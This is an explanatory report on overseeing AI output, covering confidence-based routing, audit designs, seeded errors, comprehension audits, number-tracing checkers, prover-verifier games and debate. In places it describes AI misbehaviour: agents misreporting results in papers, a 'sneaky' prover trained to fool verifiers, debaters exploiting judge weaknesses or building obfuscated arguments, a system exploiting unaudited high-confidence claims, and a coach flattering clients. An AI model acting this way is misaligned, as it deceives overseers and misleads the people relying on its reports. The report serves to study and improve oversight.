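Their other assistant broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with some factual and reading questions but failed on deception. When asked whether an AI was acting suspiciously in a conversation about gardening, the assistant produced questions about gardening. Similarly, breaking the claim "no other explanation fits the data" into questions about diesel exhaust wouldn't prompt the official to think about hospital records.

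### When assistance spreads the AI's errors

Shi and colleagues tested similar methods on 3,957 items from eight datasets, the largest known collection of this kind. The tasks included judging whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Each item received three judgements without assistance and three with each of two assistants, for a total of 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. The researchers looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, so the opportunity is probably larger than on ordinary AI output.

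The first assistant, built on Claude Sonnet, showed three candidate answers with short reasons. It shuffled them and hid its confidence to discourage raters from simply accepting the answer it ranked highest. The second, built on Gemini, divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to the rater, and drafted a final answer for the rater to review.

| | Candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
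|---|---|---|
| Overall human accuracy | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Error-catch rate | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

With assistance, raters agreed with the AI more often when it was right but caught far fewer of its errors. These changes roughly cancelled out in overall accuracy because the AI was right on about two thirds of the items.

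Assistance also lowers the highest score routing can reach, because a person who repeats the AI's errors can't correct them. At the lower catch rate, the share of items where a person can correct Sonnet falls from 12.7% to about 7%, so a perfect router would score about 72% instead of 78%.

Offering raters alternative answers didn't prevent this. In the deception dataset, when the assistant's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one only 11% of the time. The Gemini assistant was meant to leave uncertain questions to people, but in the cultural knowledge dataset it filled in 96% of the answers itself. In 86.5% of sessions, the rater had nothing left to answer.

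One item shows how a plausible reason can mislead people. A user asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and preferred a reply that ended with a question about a film they had watched. All three unassisted raters chose that reply too. Both assistants produced the objection that the film was irrelevant, and all six assisted raters chose the other reply. Raters couldn't see the earlier conversation, which had presumably mentioned the film.

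The loss of accuracy matters most where a missed error is dangerous. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, human accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% when people were given candidate answers and to 84.9% when they were given smaller questions, though accuracy on safe plans rose.

These comparisons don't prove that the assistants caused the changes. The researchers ran the three conditions as separate studies and may not have assigned raters at random. Each method used only one model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model. Neither assistant could search the web, although the AI judges in the comparison could on two datasets. On one of these, a set of factual questions, raters who saw candidate answers did 26 points worse than unassisted raters, and an assistant with search might have misled them less.

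Still, the catch rate fell by about 15 points with both assistants, and the DeepMind raters also accepted more errors when they saw the AI's verdict and reasoning. Assistance probably caused much of the fall.

### What 260 attempts at routing achieved

Shi and colleagues then tried to capture this opportunity by routing. They used four measures of confidence, including the AI's own estimate and the agreement between five of its answers, with and without statistical correction. Combining these with the datasets and the pairings of human and AI gave 260 configurations. For each, they tried several routing rules and kept the one that did best on the test items. Even with this advantage, routing scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the human and the AI.

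That comparison is harsh in one respect, since an overseer wouldn't know in advance which judge was better on each dataset. Over all the test items, the best rule for Sonnet and unassisted humans gained just under one point over the AI alone, while a perfect router would have gained about 12.

Some routers rarely or never chose humans. One rule for Gemini always chose the AI, so it missed all 418 available human corrections. Another chose humans on 54 of 3,163 items and gained 15 corrections.

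Combining assistance with routing didn't help much either. Assistance mainly improved human answers where the AI was already right, and on many of those items the router would have used the AI's answer anyway. Where the AI was wrong, some of the harm from assistance remained. Raters who used the Gemini assistant also became more confident, so the router chose their answers more often. The combination was slightly less accurate than routing with unassisted raters, though that difference could be due to chance.

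When missing a danger is worse than refusing needlessly, an overseer may do better to ignore confidence and have the robot refuse any task that either the person or the AI would refuse. Among the tasks that spelled out the objects and actions, this rule would have stopped 48 unsafe tasks and 15 safe ones that Sonnet accepted. The rule saves human time only on tasks the AI refuses, because a person has to judge every task the AI would accept.

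### Deciding what to automate

People may also behave differently when they know how confident the AI is. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used this behaviour to work out which decisions to automate. In their first experiment, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They also saw a probability that each statement was true, which came from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without internet access. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true.

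Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true. Saving effort on these statements would have made sense if participants had followed the AI, but they often overruled it and did worse than if they had agreed.

Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and *V*(*x*) the chance that a person who sees *x* judges the statement correctly. Following the AI gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The best policy is to automate the decision when that probability exceeds *V*(*x*), and otherwise to give it to a person along with *x*. In the experiment, people did better than the AI only when *x* was between 0.33 and 0.69. When *x* was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time.

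A second experiment tested the policy against several alternatives.

| Who decides | Accuracy | Human seconds per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 |
| People, with the estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| The AI | 73.3% | 0 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with the estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 |

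Dividing the work between people and the AI was more accurate than leaving it all to either one, and it took less than half as much human time as having people judge everything. Showing people the AI's estimate on uncertain statements barely helped, because a probability near 50% gives them very little information.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that participants underused the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own findings. Correcting this overconfidence would have added 1.7 points of accuracy, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Shi and colleagues' raters had the opposite problem and adopted more of the AI's errors. One possible reason is that they saw answers and arguments, which can persuade people, while Agarwal and colleagues' participants saw only a probability.

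The policy treats all errors as equally bad, so it would accept a claim with a 70% chance of being true, when the official needs 83%. The policy also relies on accurate probabilities. If an AI judge is overconfident about causal claims, the policy will automate decisions that a person should have made.

### How much review a target requires

An organisation may instead start from the reliability it needs and ask how much human review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, provide a method for this. If the AI's verdict stands on a share *c* of cases and is right on a share *a* of those, and human reviewers are right on a share *h* of the rest, then

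reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

The researchers applied the method to 16 AI agents and 750 medical audit cases. One type of case asked whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent searched the patient's record, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each agent on half of the cases and tested that threshold on the other half. An agent passed if the results showed with 95% confidence that the agent and its reviewers were at least 76% reliable.

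| Agent | Accuracy alone | Share needing review | Estimated reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review. The formula traces this difference to Sonnet's confidence, which was a better guide to its mistakes. Sonnet's verdicts were right in about 84% of the cases that skipped review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

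An agent that uses only a few confidence levels gives the overseer few thresholds to choose from. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five, and no threshold short of reviewing everything met the target on the first half of the cases. Qwen ranked its answers better than any other agent ranked theirs, but it still needed a lot of review because the nearest available threshold overshot the target. The share of cases needing review at a single target is therefore only a rough guide to how useful an agent's confidence is.

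No human reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right on 90% of the cases the router sent them, although a router is designed to send people the harder cases. They also calculated that Sonnet 5 would still pass if reviewers were right at least 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would need at least 81%. In the DeepMind study, unassisted people were right on 71% of the sentences they received. At that rate, Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail. Clinicians may do much better on medical records, but that would need to be measured.

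### Errors the AI is sure about

Routing by confidence can't catch errors the AI makes with high confidence, because people review only the low-confidence outputs. Suppose an AI judge makes 100 errors, 40 of them with high confidence. People reviewing its low-confidence verdicts would miss those 40 even if they made no mistakes, so giving them better training, more time or a better assistant wouldn't help.

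Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem, since agreement among its answers shows only that the model is consistent. A model that hasn't considered a change in hospital records could conclude 50 times that no other explanation fits the data. On unsafe household tasks, one of Shi and colleagues' routers rejected 39 human corrections because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer all five times. The human raters had also been unanimous, and the router used the AI's answer in a tie.

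This problem was worst on the tasks most relevant to safety. The researchers compared a confidence-based router with two that asked an AI model to choose a judge based only on the question. On the datasets about unsafe actions and deception, all three routers missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections. On the other five datasets, they shared only 3–4% of their misses. Xu and colleagues likewise found that confidence was no better than chance at separating right from wrong answers on deception tasks.

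Calibration, which adjusts confidence scores to match actual accuracy, isn't enough either, because a router needs wrong answers to score lower than right ones. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for routing. When Shi and colleagues compared pairs of right and wrong answers, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher on the right one about 73% of the time and Gemini's about 68%. Chance would give 50%.

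A better signal would also have to predict whether a person would do better than the AI. When Sonnet's five answers were split on cultural questions, humans won 33 of the disagreements and Sonnet won 17. On reasoning puzzles, humans won 11 and Sonnet won 17. Split answers were therefore a good reason to ask a person about cultural questions but not about puzzles.

A model's internal activity might show uncertainty that its answers don't. Shi and colleagues tried several methods of reading it on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model whose internals are open to researchers, but none consistently beat the better of the human and the AI. One, trained to predict when a human would do better, sent 96% of questions to humans. Rules based on the kind of question may not carry over to new tasks. The two routers that chose from the question alone, using patterns from Xu and colleagues' study, did about a point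 worse on average than always using the AI.

The signal also has to remain useful during training. If reviewers skip every claim that an AI system rates above 90% confidence, the audit rate for those claims is zero. By the deterrence condition, the system then benefits from making an unsupported claim whenever it rates that claim above 90%. None of these routing experiments trained a model under such a rule, so they don't show how quickly a useful confidence score would stop being useful.

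Developing a better signal will take many examples of confident errors. An overseer who reviews only low-confidence outputs will never collect any.

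## Audits and accountability for hard-to-check claims

To find errors that an AI system states confidently, someone has to examine outputs that look fine. People rarely choose to do this, because claims that are flagged or easy to check seem like a better use of their time. An organisation can instead set a rule for which claims its staff examine, and hold them responsible for checking them properly.

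### Three ways to spend 58 hours

Suppose the health department receives many reports like the one on asthma and can spend an average of 58 hours auditing each, a quarter of the time needed to check everything. The figures below are made up, but they keep the proportions from the earlier examples.

| Type of claim | Number | Hours per check | Chance of being wrong | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
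| Citation | 20 | 0.1 | 5% | 95% |
| Calculation | 15 | 2 | 10% | 90% |
| Hard claim | 5 | 40 | 20% | 40% |

An average report then contains 3.5 errors, one of them in a hard claim. In a uniform random audit, every claim has a 25% chance of being checked. In a risk-weighted audit, the department starts with the checks that prevent the most expected loss per hour. If all errors are equally harmful, it checks every citation and every calculation, which leaves 26 hours for hard claims. In an audit stratified by checkability, the department reserves 50 hours for randomly chosen hard claims and spends the other eight on all the citations and three randomly chosen calculations.

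| Average per report | Uniform | Risk-weighted | Quota for hard claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations left unexamined | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculations left unexamined | 11.25 | 0 | 12 |
| Hard claims left unexamined | 3.75 | 4.35 | 3.75 |
| Errors caught | 0.68 | 2.35 | 1.32 |
| Errors caught in hard claims | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The uniform audit is the worst of these. Auditors spend as much time on hard claims as they do under the quota, but they don't open 15 citations that would take 90 minutes in total. In about 24% of reports, they also miss all five hard claims.

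The risk-weighted audit catches the most errors, but only because its ranking accounts for how long each claim takes to check. If the department ranked claims only by their chance of being wrong, it would start with the hard-to-check ones and run out of time during the second, before checking any citations.

With the quota, the department catches about one fewer error per report than with the risk-weighted audit. Judged by catches alone, the quota is worthwhile only if an error in a hard claim does more than 22.5 times as much damage as a wrong calculation. That could be true of a claim that the whole conclusion depends on, but it is a demanding standard.

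The better argument for a quota is that the AI's error rate may depend on the audits. With the earlier figures for the deterrence condition, the department has to audit 25% of hard claims to remove the incentive to overstate them. The quota reaches that rate, while the risk-weighted audit covers only 13%. If the AI responded by getting half of its hard claims wrong instead of a fifth, the average report would still contain 2.6 errors after a risk-weighted audit and 2.2 after one with the quota. There is little evidence so far that AI systems respond to audit rates this way.

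The department also needs to find out how often hard claims are wrong. After 20 reports with the quota, it will have examined 25 hard claims, with a 12% chance of finding no errors. With the risk-weighted audit, it will have examined 13, with a 34% chance of finding none. A department that finds no errors may conclude that hard claims are safe and audit them even less.

Someone other than the AI system should decide which claims count as hard to check. Otherwise, a system trained on audit results could learn to present a hard claim, such as "no other explanation fits the data", as a routine calculation. Even with the quota, most hard claims go unexamined, so the official must still decide whether to withhold judgment on them.

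### Sampling at a mental-health service

Grow Therapy, an American company, uses both risk-weighted and random audits for an AI coach that clients can talk to between therapy sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe its use in about 350,000 conversations over ten months. They argue against having clinicians review every output, because people struggle to stay alert for rare errors and a reviewer reading hundreds of conversations could miss the serious ones.

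The service has three layers of oversight. Clinicians limit the coach's role and test the coach before release. During each conversation, a second AI model checks for signs of danger and can pause the conversation and alert the client's therapist. Afterwards, another model scores every conversation, and clinicians review a subset. They prioritize safety events, sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily, and add a random sample of unflagged ones.

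Reviewers judged flagged conversations to be lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. The flags are useful, but most poor conversations may still go unflagged. If the software flags 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20% of those are poor compared with 5% of the rest, it flags 20 poor conversations and misses 45. The random sample allows the company to estimate the 45.

Clinicians also noticed across conversations that the coach tended to side with clients in conflicts with other people. This was partly because it retained so much of the earlier conversation. When the company shortened the coach's memory, the coach's scores for avoiding flattery improved. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy and a fourth advises it, so an independent evaluation would be valuable.

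### When review is compulsory

Another approach is to make people approve each stage before the AI can continue. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) tested this in CoSLR, a tool that helps researchers produce systematic literature reviews. The user has to approve the search strategy, the choice of papers and the final report, but each approval takes only a single confirmation.

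After using the tool for about 15 minutes, 63 participants rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". On a scale from 1 to 5, 35% gave a 4 or 5, and 30% gave a 1 or 2. Those who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust its unchecked output more.

These ratings don't show that anyone skipped a check. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the compulsory ones, and Islam and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the tool was. But a log of confirmations would look the same whether or not people had read the report. The researchers suggest asking people to do more than confirm at the stages where an error would do the most harm. For example, people could be asked to open a cited source or compare particular claims with the evidence.

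Reviewers of software can keep checking the same share of changes while checking them less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) analysed code changes in open-source AI projects. In both early 2024 and mid-2026, people reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use. Over that period, their comments per line of code fell by more than half for these changes, and further for changes with detected AI use. Fewer comments could also mean that the code was cleaner or that AI reviewers had already raised the obvious problems.

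### Making people answer for their checks

People may check more carefully if they expect to have to justify their decisions. Le and Kunz tested this in *When humans stop thinking*, in six experiments with 1,370 participants. In one, participants played marketing staff who had to approve four AI-written posts for a clothes shop. Two posts contradicted the client's brief, for example by saying the shop was open all day and night. Some participants had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager. Others had to make only a basic check, and no manager would review their decisions.

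People who felt less accountable showed more complacency, which Le and Kunz define as deliberately neglecting to validate the AI's output. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the two wrong posts by about 75% and 60%, but had no clear effect on accepting the correct ones. This suggests that less complacent people were better at telling correct posts from wrong ones and weren't just rejecting more. An experiment with 160 retail workers also linked low accountability to complacency, and complacency to accepting a wrong report.

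The evidence is weaker for accountability itself. The main analyses relied on how accountable people felt, which may partly reflect how conscientious they already were. Once the analyses controlled for complacency, feeling accountable had no clear direct effect on accepting wrong posts. The instructions also combined accountability with an order to check thoroughly. Participants could find every error by comparing the output with information they were given, so the task was more like looking up a citation than judging a causal claim.

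Two of the later experiments suggest when accountability matters most. In one, low accountability had its clearest effect on complacency when participants had both a complicated procedure to follow and many other urgent tasks. In the other, on warranty claims, complacent participants were more inclined to accept wrong AI output when the company judged them on following its procedure, but there was no clear link between complacency and accepting wrong output when it judged them on results. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake following the steps for careful evaluation.

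It is difficult to judge people on results when they accept hard-to-check claims, because the results may never become known. If a mild winter caused the fall in asthma admissions, the official who credited the buses might never find out. A department could partly solve this by auditing a few of the hard-to-check claims each official accepted and telling that official what it found.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

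Cognitive forcing makes people think about a question before they can rely on the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which participants either decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, saw it only if they asked, or had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction would probably reject them.

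An initial judgement is less useful when the person has little to base it on. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment made one before seeing the AI's answer, but still became more confident in its wrong answers.

For the asthma report, it might work better to ask the official to list possible explanations before opening it. They might write down the weather, a change in hospital records and a new asthma drug, then look for each one in the text. This addresses a problem Dissanayake and colleagues observed in programmers, who often missed silent defects because they never thought of the right test. The list may still be incomplete, since an official may overlook the same explanation as the AI.

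### Seeded errors

Seeded errors are mistakes that an organisation inserts into people's work to see whether they notice. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get very little feedback.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners.

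*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) attributes the higher miss rate for rare targets mainly to people becoming less willing to report a target, not less able to see one. Several remedies failed, but a short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback kept people alert when targets became rare again. This supports seeding errors in batches with prompt feedback. It also suggests a drawback, since people who are more willing to report an error will raise more false alarms.

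Researchers have also planted errors in AI output, but mostly to measure how many of them people catch, as in *EduPanel*. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closest to testing planted errors as a form of training. Its programmers fixed more of the planted silent defects after seeing their first-round results, but the study doesn't show whether that improvement would last for months.

Overseers can also use seeded errors to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the department plants ten false claims, and its reviewers catch six of them along with nine real errors. If the planted and real errors are equally hard to catch, the reviewers have found about 60% of the real ones. That implies there were about 15 real errors, of which about six remain.

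That assumption fails if the department plants only wrong citations, because reviewers who catch those may still miss a wrong causal claim. To plant a realistic hard error, the department needs a case where it already knows the answer, such as an old report on another city where later research traced a fall in admissions to a change in hospital records.

The department would also need to plant many errors to estimate reviewers' catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch four of ten planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from 12% to 74%. The department would then have to remove every planted error before anyone acts on the report.

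### Rewards for rating difficult claims

Community Notes can't compel its volunteers to rate anything, so Wack and colleagues propose giving raters more reputation for evaluating notes on plausible claims that take effort to check. There are already leader boards for people who write many helpful notes, but none for people who rate notes.

Wack and colleagues also suggest that X send stalled notes to experienced raters who know the subject, and give professional fact-checkers the plausible claims that attract few ratings. As an illustration, they calculate that removing the penalty for difficulty would have prevented about 58,000 reposts of hard-to-check posts in their sample. This assumes the extra notes would reduce reposts as much as existing notes do.

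Nobody has tested these rewards, and X would first have to identify the difficult claims, which the survey participants in the same study barely agreed on. Raters could also earn points by guessing if X rewarded them just for submitting a rating. X could discourage this by mixing in notes that experts had already evaluated and giving credit only to people who rated those accurately.

### Comprehension audits

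Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing what people understand about AI-assisted work at companies developing the most advanced AI, where AI already writes most new code and the volume could overwhelm human reviewers. Before a company relies on the work, the people who accepted it would have to explain it to independent experts.

The auditors sample contributions, which are pieces of research or engineering that someone is responsible for, such as an experiment and its conclusions or a change to how a model is trained. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. Auditors can choose one because it is important or new, because of warning signs such as a drop in human review, or at random. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit, a random sample of 22 has a 90% chance of including at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the sample needs 45 contributions for the same chance.

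The team then attends a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes that resembles an oral exam. They get too little notice to learn the work from scratch, and they can't use AI to analyse it or produce their answers. For every important part of the contribution, at least one of them must be able to answer the auditors' questions.

The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their decisions. They also need to know the findings, including any anomalies, and how they reached them. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since often nobody knows.

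If the team fails, the company must pause release or internal use of any system that depends on the contribution until the team fixes the gap. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its permission to release systems and must withdraw affected releases. The company does not discipline individuals, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

An audit like this could help with hard-to-check claims because it tests the reasoning behind a decision without settling whether the claim is true. An auditor could ask the official which other explanations for the fall in admissions they had considered and how they had ruled them out. An official who had simply accepted the AI's conclusion would struggle to answer. But understanding a claim doesn't make it true, and under the proposed grading rules, errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures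 of comprehension.

The audits would also take a lot of time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take two auditors three months and about 1,000 hours in total, or roughly 45 hours per audit. The company's staff would spend another 150 hours, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access.

No company has tried the method. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules are immature, that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that auditors may hesitate to fail a company they depend on for access or income. A pilot that found no gaps in the staff's understanding of their work would also be hard to interpret, because the audit might have been too weak to expose them.

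### Limiting what reviewers receive

A leading conference in theoretical computer science has adopted a simpler rule of the same kind. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, authors can submit at most five papers each, and every paper needs a video of an author explaining it. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may use AI.

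ICLR, a machine-learning conference, is limiting submissions for 2027 from groups of authors who don't provide a reviewer. Last year it rejected a quarter of the papers from such groups without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. ICLR says many papers from these groups were excellent, so the limit could exclude good work. Unlike a comprehension audit, the limit doesn't test whether authors understand what they submit.

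## Making claims easier to check

Audits change which claims people examine, but not how hard each claim is to check. Developers can also change the output so that the same claim takes less work to check. People still have to use judgement with these designs, but the question they have to judge can be smaller.

### Tracing a number to its source

AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them. A reader who doubts a number in such a paper may have to find it among thousands of entries in the agent's files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) studied 135 papers that nine agents had written on open research problems. An AI judge had passed only 21 of them on research integrity.

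To find out whether the agents were inventing results, the researchers labelled 256 numbers by hand, of which 211 were results and the rest were mostly settings. The agents' files supported 158 of the 211. Another 47 appeared in the files, but as the result of something else, and only 6 had no source there. One paper gave 1.57 as a measure of computing overhead, but the matching entry was a timer reading of 1.57 seconds. Others reported a standard deviation as an average, or gave the old method's score as the new one's. Finding a number in the files is therefore weak evidence for the claim. A simple search accepted at least 87% of the unsupported claims.

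Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes:

1. It collects the words around the number, or the row and column labels if the number is in a table.
2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the same number.
3. It scores how well the words in each entry's label match the words around the claim.
4. It repeats this with ten slightly different numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 in place of 0.4583. It certifies the claim only if the real number reaches a minimum score and beats all ten.

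It certified 85 claims, and 78 of them were traceable. But it certifies only about a third of the traceable claims in a typical paper, partly because it performs poorly when a sentence contains several numbers or when many results have similar labels.

The researchers also gave the evidence to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the traceable claims but accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones (36%), while the checker accepted 7. These counts make the model look worse than it is, because the checker accepts far fewer claims of any kind. On the 129 claims that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 89% of the claims the model accepted were traceable, the same share as for the checker.

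| Who accepted the claim | Claims | Traceable | Untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 52 | 51 | 1 |
| Only the AI model | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Only the checker | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Neither | 22 | 3 | 19 |

This suggests that a person could start with the 27 claims the model rejected, which include 24 of the 35 untraceable ones, then check the 50 that only the model accepted and skip the 52 that both accepted. A typical paper would leave more to review, because the sample had an unusually large share of certified claims.

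Someone still has to judge whether the experiment was sound. In the asthma report, a checker like this could confirm that "admissions fell by 11.4%" came from the age-adjusted analysis, not the raw counts, but the official would still have to judge whether adjusting for age was enough. Developers could avoid many of these errors by having software insert numbers from the result files, so that the agent never retypes them.

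### Training a model to write checkable solutions

A prover-verifier game trains one model, the prover, to write solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this method at OpenAI on school maths problems. The researchers had found that rewarding a model only for right answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

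The training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score solutions, using a mix of right and wrong ones from earlier provers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns the most for right solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The developers add the new solutions to the mix and train a fresh verifier on it.

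Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. In one example, the flaw was an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem. Meanwhile, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as they had judged the original model's, and the helpful prover was far more accurate than the original model.

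The method has two drawbacks. Contractors got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the training may also produce a model that is better at fooling people, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover was also only about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for a model trained only for right answers, a gap researchers call the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use separate models to avoid the accuracy lost when one model is trained to be both correct and checkable. They first train a solver to get right answers, then a translator to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. In their test with small, older models, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs scored 22.3%. The translated solutions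 were shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found them easier to check.

A translator can also make errors harder to notice. If the solver is wrong, the translator still has to write up its answer, and a clear write-up could make that answer more persuasive. Kim and Lee's reward partly counters this by penalising the most convincing write-ups of wrong answers.

Both studies needed a set of known answers for training. Such a set exists for school maths but not for claims like "no other explanation fits the data", and neither study tested whether training a model to write checkable solutions also makes its claims of this kind easier to check. The reader still has to confirm that the solution answers the question asked.

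### Critique and debate

In critique, an AI system points out a possible flaw and a person decides whether it is real. This could help people notice omissions. The official may never have thought of a change in hospital records, but if a critic suggests it, they can ask the hospital when its coding rules changed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2022 study in which critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

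In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other, and a judge decides which is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a version in 2018 in which the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until it becomes a question the judge can answer directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. One AI claims that a function returns the wrong value, and the other traces the function step by step. The dispute narrows to one call to a software library, then to whether the documentation matches the installed version, which the human judge can check just by looking up the version number.

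In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. Some participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific topic, such as mirror life, then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for either the right or the wrong statement.

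| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but participants started below the 50% they could have reached by guessing at random. The percentages imply that about 90 people read a debate and 80 used the adviser, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that debate helps from a larger pool, which included people who later discussed the debate in groups. In that pool, 61.3% were right after reading the debate. Discussing it in groups did not improve accuracy further.

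Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy. Participants who reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but made up little more than a quarter of the pool. Their accuracy is still too low for the official, who needs an 83% chance that a claim is true before accepting it.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debates about COVID-19 claims on people with differing beliefs. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

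Carro and colleagues found less consistent results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps weaker AI judges. It also cites an earlier comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best but all four became less successful as the overseen AI grew stronger.

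Developers can also use the judge's verdict to train the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which this training made models more accurate at maths but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Developers would therefore need to keep testing whether the winning arguments are true.

### When nobody can find the flaw

Debate can fail even when both debaters know that an argument is wrong. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. A quick mathematical test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of these claims must be false. But there is no known fast way to find the factors, so the honest debater can't say which range contains one. If the rules require naming the false claim, the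 honest debater will probably lose.

An obfuscated argument contains an error that is hard to locate. Such arguments have arisen naturally in debate experiments. The claim that "no other explanation fits the data" has a similar structure. An AI could list ten rival explanations and claim to have ruled out each one, while an official reviewing the list suspects that something is wrong but can't say where.

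Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which one AI, the prover, divides its argument into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller subclaims until a human judges the last one. The prover earns reward by correctly identifying errors in the estimates.

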